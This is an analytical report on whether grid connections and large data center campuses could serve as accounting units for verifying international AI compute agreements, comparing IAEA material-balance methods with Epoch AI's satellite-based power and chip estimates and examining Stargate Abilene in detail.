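# Grid Connections and Gigawatt Campuses as Units for Accounting for AI Compute

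## What an accounting unit must do, and why a grid connection is a candidate

"Compute" usually means the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. The largest systems need many thousands of specialised chips working together for months. These chips sit in data centers, which supply them with electricity and remove their heat. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit what states and companies do with this equipment, or at least let each party check what the others have. Any such agreement depends on accounting, in which each party declares what it holds and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The parties must agree beforehand on what they are counting and where one entry ends and the next begins. The accounting unit is the bounded thing for which a party makes its declaration.

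One candidate is the large data center campus, a cluster of buildings that share land, power equipment, an owner or an operator. The biggest are planned to reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, MW) or more, which requires substations, cooling plant, land and permits that are hard to hide. There are also few enough large campuses for an inspectorate to visit them all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. That number has surely grown, but it is still tiny compared with the number of frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement proposals, uses a count of 20.2 million worldwide from the research organisation Epoch AI. It is less clear whether inspectors would learn enough from visiting campuses. The best-developed example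 of this kind of accounting comes from nuclear inspection.

### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to make sure that no one diverts their material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the model text for its agreements with states. The accounting unit in that text is the material balance area. An area qualifies if inspectors can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer into or out of it, and can use procedures fixed in advance to determine the stock inside when they need to. The definition does not refer to fences or owners. A material balance area can be one part of a plant, or the IAEA can merge several areas at separate sites into one if its verification needs allow.

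The material is measured at key measurement points, which are places where it appears in a measurable form, such as the inputs, outputs and stores of an area. The same text gives the IAEA criteria for drawing the areas. Their size should depend on how accurately inspectors can establish the balance, and their boundaries should use walls, seals and cameras that make unmeasured transfers unlikely. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, a provision that would interest any AI company.

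For each area and period the inspectors then strike a balance, which the IAEA (2022) sets out in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is "material unaccounted for", PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical stock at the end. Where a plant handles separate, intact items such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation. Where it handles powders and liquids, measurement error makes some discrepancy normal. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. For 800 kg of plutonium, that is 8 kg, the amount from which the IAEA considers a nuclear explosive possible. Inspectors usually raise an alarm at two or three standard deviations, or 16 to 24 kg in this example, so they could mistake the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb for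 measurement error. A boundary can therefore be physically clear and still enclose too much for the accounts to be useful.

The balance also depends on knowing every way in and out, because a pipe missing from the drawings would bypass all the key measurement points. Under INFCIRC/153, the state therefore gives the IAEA design information before nuclear material enters a new plant. This covers the plant's purpose, nominal capacity, location, layout and accounting procedures. The state also reports relevant modifications early enough for inspectors to adjust. In design information verification, IAEA inspectors visit the newly built plant to confirm that it matches the state's description. They return periodically, and may do so until the IAEA has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned.

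### Where computing differs from uranium

Part of this carries over easily to chips. They are items that an inspector with access can count, so a balance of chips inside a campus should come out at zero, as it should for fuel assemblies.

An AI agreement is mostly about what the chips do, and computing is not a conserved material. Uranium that leaves one account has to appear in another or be recorded as a loss. An hour of computing leaves no such material to track and doesn't change the chip, and an hour when the chip sits idle is lost. An inspector who counts 100,000 chips in January and the same 100,000 in June knows that nobody removed any, but not what they computed in between.

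Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a substitute that they call compute accounting. The inspector estimates the total computing that took place and compares it with the amount that the declared work can explain. In one version, the unit is the chip-hour:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

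Utilisation here means the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful model operations. Inspectors have to assume a high value, because otherwise an operator with efficient chips could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours for undeclared work. But a high value can make honest operators with lower utilisation look as if they are cheating. For example, a company might use one million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and declare all its work truthfully. An inspector who assumes 50%, a level that Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, can explain only 800,000 chip-hours, so the company appears to be hiding a fifth of its computing. These numbers are illustrative, but a gap of that size would make a nuclear material balance useless. Baker and colleagues suggest better estimates of achievable utilisation and technical help for operators who fall short of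 it. They list workload modelling among the problems that still need research.

### From the transmission line to the chip

A grid connection gives inspectors something physical to measure at the edge of the site. The grid interconnection is the point where the site's electrical equipment joins the utility's network, and the utility normally has a meter there. Electricity arrives over a transmission line, typically at more than 100,000 volts, and transformers at the substation lower the voltage. Cables then carry the power to the buildings, where more transformers bring it down to a few hundred volts. It passes through switchgear and battery-backed supplies to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers, where power supplies convert it for the chips. Nearly all of it ends as heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove the heat use more electricity.

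Four terms describe the steps between the meter reading and the computing.

- IT power is the power capacity available to the computing equipment, leaving out cooling and other facility loads.
- Peak PUE (for "power usage effectiveness") is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity.
- Behind-the-meter power is electricity that the site generates or stores on its own side of the utility meter, so that the meter does not record it as supply.
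- An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the data sheet of an Nvidia server to estimate that a campus with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW of IT power, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole site needs 156 MW. If on-site gas turbines supply half of this, the utility's meter shows 78 MW at full load. An analyst who took that for the entire supply would divide by 1.2 and then by 1.3 kilowatts and estimate 50,000 chips, half the true number.

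The estimate can also be wrong because of the chips. According to the same work, chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. If the operator replaces the H100s with chips one year further along that trend, the same 130 MW supports about 160,000 H100e, but the meter reading stays the same. A meter reading is therefore at best a measure of power, and converting it into computing capacity also requires knowing what else supplies the site and what kind of chips it houses.

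Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip might require changes to the design of every server. A site-wide reading is a less accurate measure of the AI chips' power use because it includes ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, which the inspector has to estimate and subtract. The nuclear rule about the size of an area applies to power in the same way. Baker and colleagues also think that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the metered power with the cooling plant, the electrical equipment and the heat the site gives off. These checks would amount to design information verification for a data center.

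### The meter, the fence and the owner

So far "the boundary" has meant the electrical boundary, at the meter. A campus also has a physical boundary at the fence and a legal boundary around whatever a given company owns or operates. In the simplest case, one company owns the land, the buildings and the chips, and takes all its power through one substation, so the three boundaries coincide.

The fence, the meter and the legal boundary can easily enclose different things. A single fence may enclose two substations with two meters, or one substation may serve two neighbouring sites. Turbines inside the fence can be behind the meter, but so can a power plant across the road that feeds the campus over a private line. The legal boundary may differ again, because often one firm owns the chips, another runs the buildings and a third runs its work on the chips. A sale or a new lease can change the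 legal boundary overnight without moving the fence or the meter.

Writers on the subject do not all start from the same unit. Baker and colleagues define a cluster as a set of chips under the control of a single entity, even if the chips are spread over many places, and a data center as the facility that houses one or more clusters. A cluster can therefore span several campuses, and a campus can contain several clusters. Epoch AI uses its own definition of a data center for its database of large sites. INFCIRC/153 avoids some of this difficulty because the party to the agreement is a state, which is answerable for all peaceful nuclear activity in its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. A treaty between states on AI could do the same, and a change of owner within one country would then not move a campus from one party's declaration to another's. Inspectors would still need to know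 which company can give them access to the site and whose work they are inspecting.

The alternatives to the campus as an accounting unit are the individual chip, the rack, the hall (a room or building full of racks) and the cloud region (a group of data centers that a provider sells as one location).

### Hidden clusters and hidden uses

What an accounting unit must do depends on how a party might cheat. Baker and colleagues start from declarations, in which organisations report the large clusters they own and what they use them for. One task is to check that the declared uses are genuine and within the rules. The other is to make sure that nothing is missing from the declarations, which Baker and colleagues split into two problems that people tend to conflate when they talk about "secret AI projects".

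A party can make undeclared use of a known cluster. The building is listed and the chips are in place, but for some weeks they train a model that appears in no report. A party can also have a cluster that it never declared. Baker and colleagues distinguish between undeclared clusters that stand alone at secret sites and those inside data centers that inspectors already know about.

A list of grid connections helps most against secret sites, because a large cluster needs a large power supply, which someone has to build. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state could perhaps power a hidden site without the grid. Against an extra cluster in a known building, the list helps only if the added load is big enough to notice and the operator has no innocent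 explanation for it. Against undeclared use of declared chips, it may not help at all. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Inspectors who monitored every grid connection but not the data halls would mostly push cheating into known buildings.

Size also limits the campus's usefulness as a unit, making it plausible for an agreement about the very largest systems but poor for anything much smaller. Satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, according to work that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail. Baker and colleagues count "thousands" of high-end chips as large-scale, but 5,000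 H100s and their servers draw only about 6.5 MW. A threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips, which they mention as a practical alternative, would be well above 10 MW.

### An idea under examination

None of the published proposals examined here formally adopts the grid interconnection as its accounting unit, though one may exist elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Five of the eight include monitoring power consumption, always to find hidden facilities, and seven include a registry of chip locations. None of the categories has parties declare their holdings by grid connection. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly requires owners to declare clusters of chips above a threshold, and treats unusually high power use at a site as grounds for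 an in-person inspection.

Baker and colleagues prefer compute to electricity as the thing to account for because electricity has many uses besides AI, and a system that had to account for all of it would intrude on activities unrelated to AI. This is a good argument against recording megawatt-hours, but a weaker one against using the grid connection as a boundary within which a party would still declare chips. The connection also has an advantage, according to the draft treaty, because electricity data is likely to be less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share with an international inspectorate.

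Real campuses are the place to test the idea, and for each of them there are three things to ask.

- *Can outsiders find and delimit the unit?* They need to locate the campus, and also to say which buildings, substations and generators belong to it. If two careful analysts draw the line differently, so will two governments.
- *Does what crosses the boundary reveal the computing capacity inside?* Power, fuel, water and heat all cross it. The worked example shows how far an estimate can drift when turbines or newer chips are missing from the calculation, so the answer has to come with a margin of error.
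- *Does a change inside show at the boundary?* The change might be a new generation of chips, a new tenant, or a switch from serving customers to training a model. Training can leave a recognisable pattern in a site's power draw, but a change of tenant need not alter the load by a single megawatt.

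## Estimating a campus from outside: Epoch AI's database

Since November 2025, Epoch AI has kept a public database of large AI data centers. It started with 13 sites, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW) and a total facility power of 19.6 GW. Epoch AI's analysts use satellite images, permits and company statements, and have no right to enter any of the sites. Their position is much like that of a government checking a rival's declaration before any inspector has visited, except that many of the companies they study announce their sites in public.

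### Finding a site and recognising it

Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the work into discovery, research and analysis. Most leads come from text: company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and Epoch AI's older list of chip clusters. For example, a *New York Times* report alerted the analysts to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings that might be data centers, and matched them to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, the analysts also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

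From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI identifies it by a combination of three features. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A substation is also nearby, because even a site that starts on its own power plant almost always joins the grid eventually. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Most of the features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the small fans on some chillers require better than 30. The features also vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation is often indoors.

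None of this directly shows that the chips inside are AI chips. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many ordinary data centers draw as much. Analysts therefore can't identify an AI site by the size of its load and have to judge from the amount of cooling. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI reports cooling capacity typical of AI work in two of the three zones of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and its timeline of AI buildings leaves out the third.

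Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, and the application often includes the number and size of the generators, blueprints and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup generators to carry the whole site at peak load, which makes the permit a rough guide to total power. But some install much less backup capacity, and Epoch AI finds that this is increasingly common at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change, whereas a new image shows what has been built. The analysts also use drone video and thermal images of some sites to tell whether a finished building is running.

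### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Since the electricity ends as heat, the size of the cooling plant is a clue to the power of the computers. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

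IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The calculation includes a cooling overhead because the cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity lies between IT power and total facility power. The methodology gives no default value for this overhead. For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence for another value. It bases these defaults partly on reported averages, such as 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more in an Uptime Institute survey and 1.09 across Google's sites in 2025. Peak values should be slightly higher than averages because cooling plants use the most power on hot days.

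The choice of default peak PUE matters when an inspector estimates IT power from the power supply. A supply of 140 MW supports 100 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and about 117 MW at 1.2.

### From megawatts to chips

If the analysts know how many chips a site has and of what type, they can calculate its IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

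The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but it seldom has the data. Usually it has to go the other way and estimate the chips from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

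The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI takes this overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses 1.74 for both overheads together, which comes from the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system with 72 B200 chips. The number in the last formula is the H100's peak speed. It is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which applies only with a shortcut called sparsity that most AI work does not use.

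One building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, shows how the steps fit together. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the building at 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 B200 chips, or 2.06 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The chip itself accounts for a little under 1.2 kW of this, and overheads account for the rest.

103,000 kW ÷ 2.06 kW per chip = 50,000 chips

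50,000 chips × 5.03 × 10^15 operations per second = 2.51 × 10^20 operations per second

2.51 × 10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) = about 127,000 H100e

At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole building would need about 144 MW.

Even a published chip count can be misread. A "GB200" contains two B200 chips, so a reader could take a company's "50,000 GB200s" to mean 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has found that companies usually mean 50,000 chips, and it compares sources to check. A treaty would have to define "chip" carefully enough to prevent this twofold error, which is larger than most errors that come from the cooling.

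Abilene is also an unusually easy case because Crusoe, a data center company involved in the project, has reported the power of each building. At most sites, analysts have to infer the chip type from the site's owner. Epoch AI separately estimates which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it therefore assumes a mix of two recent versions of Google's own chip, the TPU. This reasoning could be circular, since some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's analysis of the same data centers, but the analysts say that they use only the independent parts.

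Other firms use the same approach but sometimes reach different chip counts. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, one of xAI's sites in Memphis. It estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. At the 2.06 kW per chip from Abilene, 200 MW would support only about 97,000 chips, and fewer after deducting cooling overhead. The two firms' chip estimates could therefore differ by more than a tenth even if they agreed on the number and capacity of the chillers.

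### How accurate the estimates are

The best check of Epoch AI's cooling model comes from a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from these the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At the industry standard of 3 gallons a minute per "cooling tower ton", and 4,396 watts per ton, that is about 212 MW, less than 1% from the prediction.

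This is encouraging, but Epoch AI has known the true cooling capacity of a site in only two cases. In others it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. The errors were larger before the analysts tuned the model, partly on these same reference values, so the range partly measures how well the model fits cases they had already seen. Based on product specifications, the real cooling capacity could be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice.

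Overall, Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI estimates 824 MW for all eight buildings at Abilene, so a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. The width of that range is greater than the entire IT power of xAI's first Memphis site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 340 MW. The Abilene estimate is probably more certain than this, because Epoch AI could compare six estimates of the site's power and Oracle has disclosed the capacity of six buildings. The factor of 1.4 is a better guide to sites where the owner discloses nothing, which are the sites that would worry an inspector.

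If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.3. The roughly comparable figure in nuclear accounting is the 1% that the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant. An inspectorate that questioned only declarations more than two standard deviations from its estimate would accept anything between about 490 and 1,390 MW for a campus it had estimated at 824 MW. Using images alone, it would often catch a party that declared half its true capacity or less, but it would not catch one that left out a single building.

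Some errors come from misreading the equipment. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the cooling model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The same mistake would have been harder to spot if the estimate had been plausible. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, though one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. For these, analysts need permits, company statements or a chip count. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

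Timing adds another source of error. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Prometheus would pass 1 GW of total facility power in May 2026, and Abilene in July. At the end of August its estimate for Prometheus was 471 MW of IT power, well short of 1 GW of facility power at either default PUE. Abilene had 412 MW in late July. Some of the "current" figures are also partly forecasts. The latest image of Abilene dates from late July 2026, but Epoch AI counts the last two buildings as operational from 1 November because earlier ones took about seven months to start operating after reaching a similar stage. A quarter of the 824 MW therefore depends on an assumed pace of construction. A declaration that took effect on a fixed date would need better evidence.

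### Computing capacity per megawatt

Even an exact figure for IT power would not determine a campus's computing capacity. The last column of the table divides capacity in H100e by IT power to show how much the ratio varies across five sites, including two from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
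| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPUs of several generations | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. Computing capacity per megawatt differs more than sixfold between Abilene and Zhangbei, much more than the factor of 1.4 in the power estimates. Some of these differences could come from Epoch AI's assumptions. At Horinger, Epoch AI reduces the number of chips to allow for a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, so empty racks may explain part of the site's low capacity per megawatt. Using a measure other than peak 8-bit speed could also narrow or widen the gaps.

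The ratio also changes within a single site. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e on 278 MW, or about 720 per megawatt. In July, xAI installed 30,000 B200s, which added 76,000 H100e and 62 MW, or about 1,230 per megawatt. Applying the earlier ratio to the added power would have understated the new capacity by two-fifths.

According to FAS, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024, before the database existed, that satellite imagery was of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from the images. The FAS report agrees that satellites cannot see the chips, but argues that the images are still useful for checking visible infrastructure and construction and for making broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report's assessment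 of the method isn't entirely independent.

Epoch AI's results weaken the objection about power more than the rest of it. For most sites, outsiders can now estimate power capacity to within a factor of 1.4, which is close enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one. Consumption is harder to estimate, since data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity and a still image does not show how hard the chips are working. Heim and Pilz still appear to be right about chip type, which Epoch AI infers from sales records, company disclosures and reasoning about who owns what. Its estimate of the number of chips depends on the type, so a party that secretly installed an unexpected chip could mislead analysts about both.

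### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The 13 sites at launch covered about 15%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI also estimates the world total, using its records of chip sales.

A site can be missing from the database without being hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and the threshold for inclusion is roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, with a lower bar outside the United States, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A well-funded inspectorate could add many older and smaller sites, but it would have a long list to check. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate is about 500 data centers above 10 MW, with a 70% interval of 335 to 1,325, as Koopmanschap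 and Barten report. This is probably an undercount because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Most of these data centers would contain no AI chips. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center power use in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

A state that wants to cheat could keep each site below the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a state splitting a training run on 100,000 H100s across 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw well under 10 MW, and the paper argues that the state could fairly easily disguise the extra cooling. Splitting the run would make it less efficient, but a government could accept even a 30% loss. The threat is plausible but unproven, because techniques for training across distant sites have worked mainly at small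 scale. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards and monitoring data center construction. Baker and colleagues likewise see satellite images mainly as a way to choose suspect sites for inspection, and expect them to become less useful as training spreads over smaller clusters.

### Where one campus ends

Epoch AI's definition of a data center determines which buildings go into each estimate. Epoch counts one or more buildings as a single data center if they are near each other, run hardware specialised for AI, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It sets no fixed limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. The buildings don't need to be networked together or share a substation.

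The rule keeps one company's chips together, which suits a database about who has how much computing power. But it accepts either a shared owner or a shared operator, so it can group the same building in two ways. If a landlord runs two neighbouring buildings, one full of Meta's chips and the other full of Microsoft's, the rule could group the first with Meta's other buildings because Meta owns the chips, or with the Microsoft building because the same landlord operates both. An analyst can settle this by judgement, but two governments enforcing a limit would need a rule that gives only one answer.

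Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, shows how much a data center's boundary can differ when it is drawn by owner rather than by electrical connection. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of buildings spread along the full length of a business park. Of the 27 buildings in its timeline, some are conventional data centers, some belong to QTS and Vantage, which lease out data center space, and 18 are weatherproof tents. Epoch AI counts them all as one data center because Meta owns the chips. It lists the Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same park separately, even if one of them is closer to a Meta building than the next Meta building is.

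An electrical boundary would divide Prometheus into several units. The tents come in three sets of six, and each set has its own gas-fired power plant: Socrates South, Socrates North and, from 2028, Socrates the Younger. Each plant and its tents would make one unit, and the permanent buildings would form one or more others, depending on how the utility connects them. To get Meta's total, an inspector would have to add up the units and check that no building was missed or counted twice. But nobody would have to decide whether a building that Vantage owns and Meta fills with chips counts as Meta's or Vantage's.

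The smaller units also helped Epoch AI work out what was running. On 31 August 2026 a drone with an infrared camera filmed Socrates South and its six tents. Turbines rated at a combined 138.8 MW, about 69% of the plant's 200 MW, appeared to be operating. The roof vents were hot on four of the six tents, or 67%, so the supply and the load roughly agreed. A turbine's actual output can differ from its rating, and with only six tents, the match could be a coincidence. The analysts could make the comparison only because they knew which plant fed which tents.

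Epoch AI has less evidence for the campus as a whole. A later version of its database lists Prometheus at 676 MW and 770,000 H100e. The earlier timeline had forecast exactly these values for 30 November, when the two remaining tents at Socrates South and all six at Socrates North were due to start.

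## Stargate Abilene: a grid-connected campus with many owners

Stargate Abilene lies just outside Abilene, in west Texas. It is the first campus of Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank plan to build very large data centers across the United States. It should be one of the easier cases for testing the campus as an accounting unit, because the buildings are nearly identical, the site connects to the public grid, and both the companies and Texas regulators have published a good deal about it.

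### The site plan

The campus covers 1,100 acres (about 4.5 square kilometres), according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants*, an investigation by the news outlet Floodlight. It has eight single-storey data centers. Epoch AI puts each at 103 MW of IT power, or 824 MW together. Grid power arrives through two substations. One, rated at 200 MW, dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024. The other, rated at 1 GW, looked complete in a satellite image from late July 2026. Ten gas turbines stand beside Building 2.

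The older substation was in place two years before anyone cleared land for the data centers. A register of grid connections would have listed it early, but the entry would not have indicated an AI campus.

Crusoe, the developer, submitted an air permit application in January 2025, which the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality has put online (TCEQ, 2025). The drawings show Building 2 as four wings around a central core, with four fenced yards for generators and electrical equipment. They label an underground 34.5-kilovolt cable with the name of Lancium, the company that holds the land and the grid connection. Five turbines made by GE feed Building 1, and five made by Solar Turbines feed Building 2.

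These drawings correspond to the design information in nuclear safeguards. The plot plan appears to have room for twelve turbines, six of each make, but the applicant requests ten in the text of the application. Epoch AI's satellite image from September 2025 shows five turbines in place and five under construction, which supports the figure in the text.

An inspector would also have to recognise the campus under several names. It is the Longhorn Data Center in the air permit, "Ludicrous" in the architects' drawings, and "Project Plaid" in a state building filing for Building 3, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025). The air permit applicant was Abilene DC 1, LLC. A search for "Stargate" or "OpenAI" could miss all of these records, so a declaration would have to identify the site by its coordinates.

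### Is the gas plant a backup?

The turbines are behind the meter, so the utility's readings don't include their output. That omits up to 360 MW if the turbines run all year, but almost nothing if they run only when the grid fails.

Accounts of the turbines' purpose differ. Crusoe told Floodlight they will serve only as backup. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, an entry in a database of oil and gas plants, marks the plant as not for emergency or backup use. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by an energy analytics firm, quotes Crusoe as saying the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid. But Cleanview thinks the turbines may have first been the main power supply for training, and would become a backup once the full grid connection was ready.

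The air permit application lists five turbines of 38 MW and five of 34.1 MW, for a total of 360.5 MW. It gives each turbine's expected running time as 8,760 hours in any 12 months, which is every hour of the year. It limits the diesel generators, which it describes as emergency equipment, to between 100 and 300 hours. On paper, the gas plant is therefore a regular supply, but the application doesn't show how often Crusoe runs the turbines, because a permit of this kind sets a maximum and a developer has good reason to ask for a high one.

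A later application is just as ambiguous. According to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* for permit 182267, the plant's owner wants to burn diesel in each of the five GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year and gas for the remaining hours. A second fuel is useful in a backup plant because the gas supply can fail at the same time as the grid, but the request covers the whole year.

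There is little direct evidence of how Crusoe uses the turbines. Thermal images that Floodlight took in late March 2026 show one of the ten turbines running, when only Buildings 1 and 2 were in operation. Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building implies a full load of 294 MW for the two, so one turbine could supply about an eighth of it. The turbine might also have been running as a test.

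The size of the diesel generators supports Crusoe's account. The application lists 18 of them with a combined 43.5 MW, about a seventh of what Buildings 1 and 2 need at full load. Only the turbines could power those two buildings through a long grid failure. Floodlight counts 62 diesel generators under the current permits. If the others are of similar size, all 62 would cover less than a sixth of the whole campus's load. Estimating the size of the campus from its diesel generators would therefore give a figure that is far too low.

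The older substation, however, supports Cleanview's account. Epoch AI judges that 200 MW is enough for Buildings 1 and 2, but their combined IT power is 206 MW without cooling. At the usual average of 60% to 80% of capacity, they would draw about 175 to 235 MW. The two buildings could have needed the turbines at busy times until the larger substation was ready, unless the 2024 expansion raised the older substation's capacity above 200 MW.

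The turbines probably became a backup as the grid connection grew, though they may have been more than that in the first months. An inspector could not rely on this, because the permit allows Crusoe to change how it uses them at any hour. At full output, the turbines could supply nearly a third of the load of all eight buildings, or the load of about two and a half buildings. Metering them would solve this problem and would be easy, since all ten are in one yard, but the agreement would have to provide for those meters as well as the utility's.

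### Dating the build-out

The construction of the campus took about two and a half years. The table gives the evidence for each step.

| Date | Step | Evidence | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing for Buildings 1 and 2 | Satellite imagery | Observed |
| 21 and 30 August 2024 | State permits for the turbines | Air permit file at TCEQ | Confirmed |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | Construction of the gas plant | Satellite imagery, in Cleanview's analysis | Observed |
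| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 in operation | Satellite imagery, and Crusoe's statement that the first phase was live on 30 September | Confirmed to within days |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 in operation | Completion date in a state building filing, consistent with an image from January | Estimate |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in operation | Image from 24 March, and a post by Oracle on 22 April | Estimate |
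| 28 July 2026 | Larger substation complete | Satellite imagery | Observed, but could be earlier |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 delivered | Oracle's earnings call | Confirmed as the latest possible date |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 in operation | Pace of work on Building 3 | Estimate |

The estimates are weakest once work moves indoors, because no image or filing shows when the chips started working. The state filing for Building 3 gave 21 March 2026 as the completion date. A satellite image from three days later showed Buildings 3 and 4 apparently complete, so the filing was accurate about the construction. But fewer cars were parked outside than at Buildings 1 and 2, and on 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW were operational at Abilene, which covers only the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore allowed another month and settled on 23 May.

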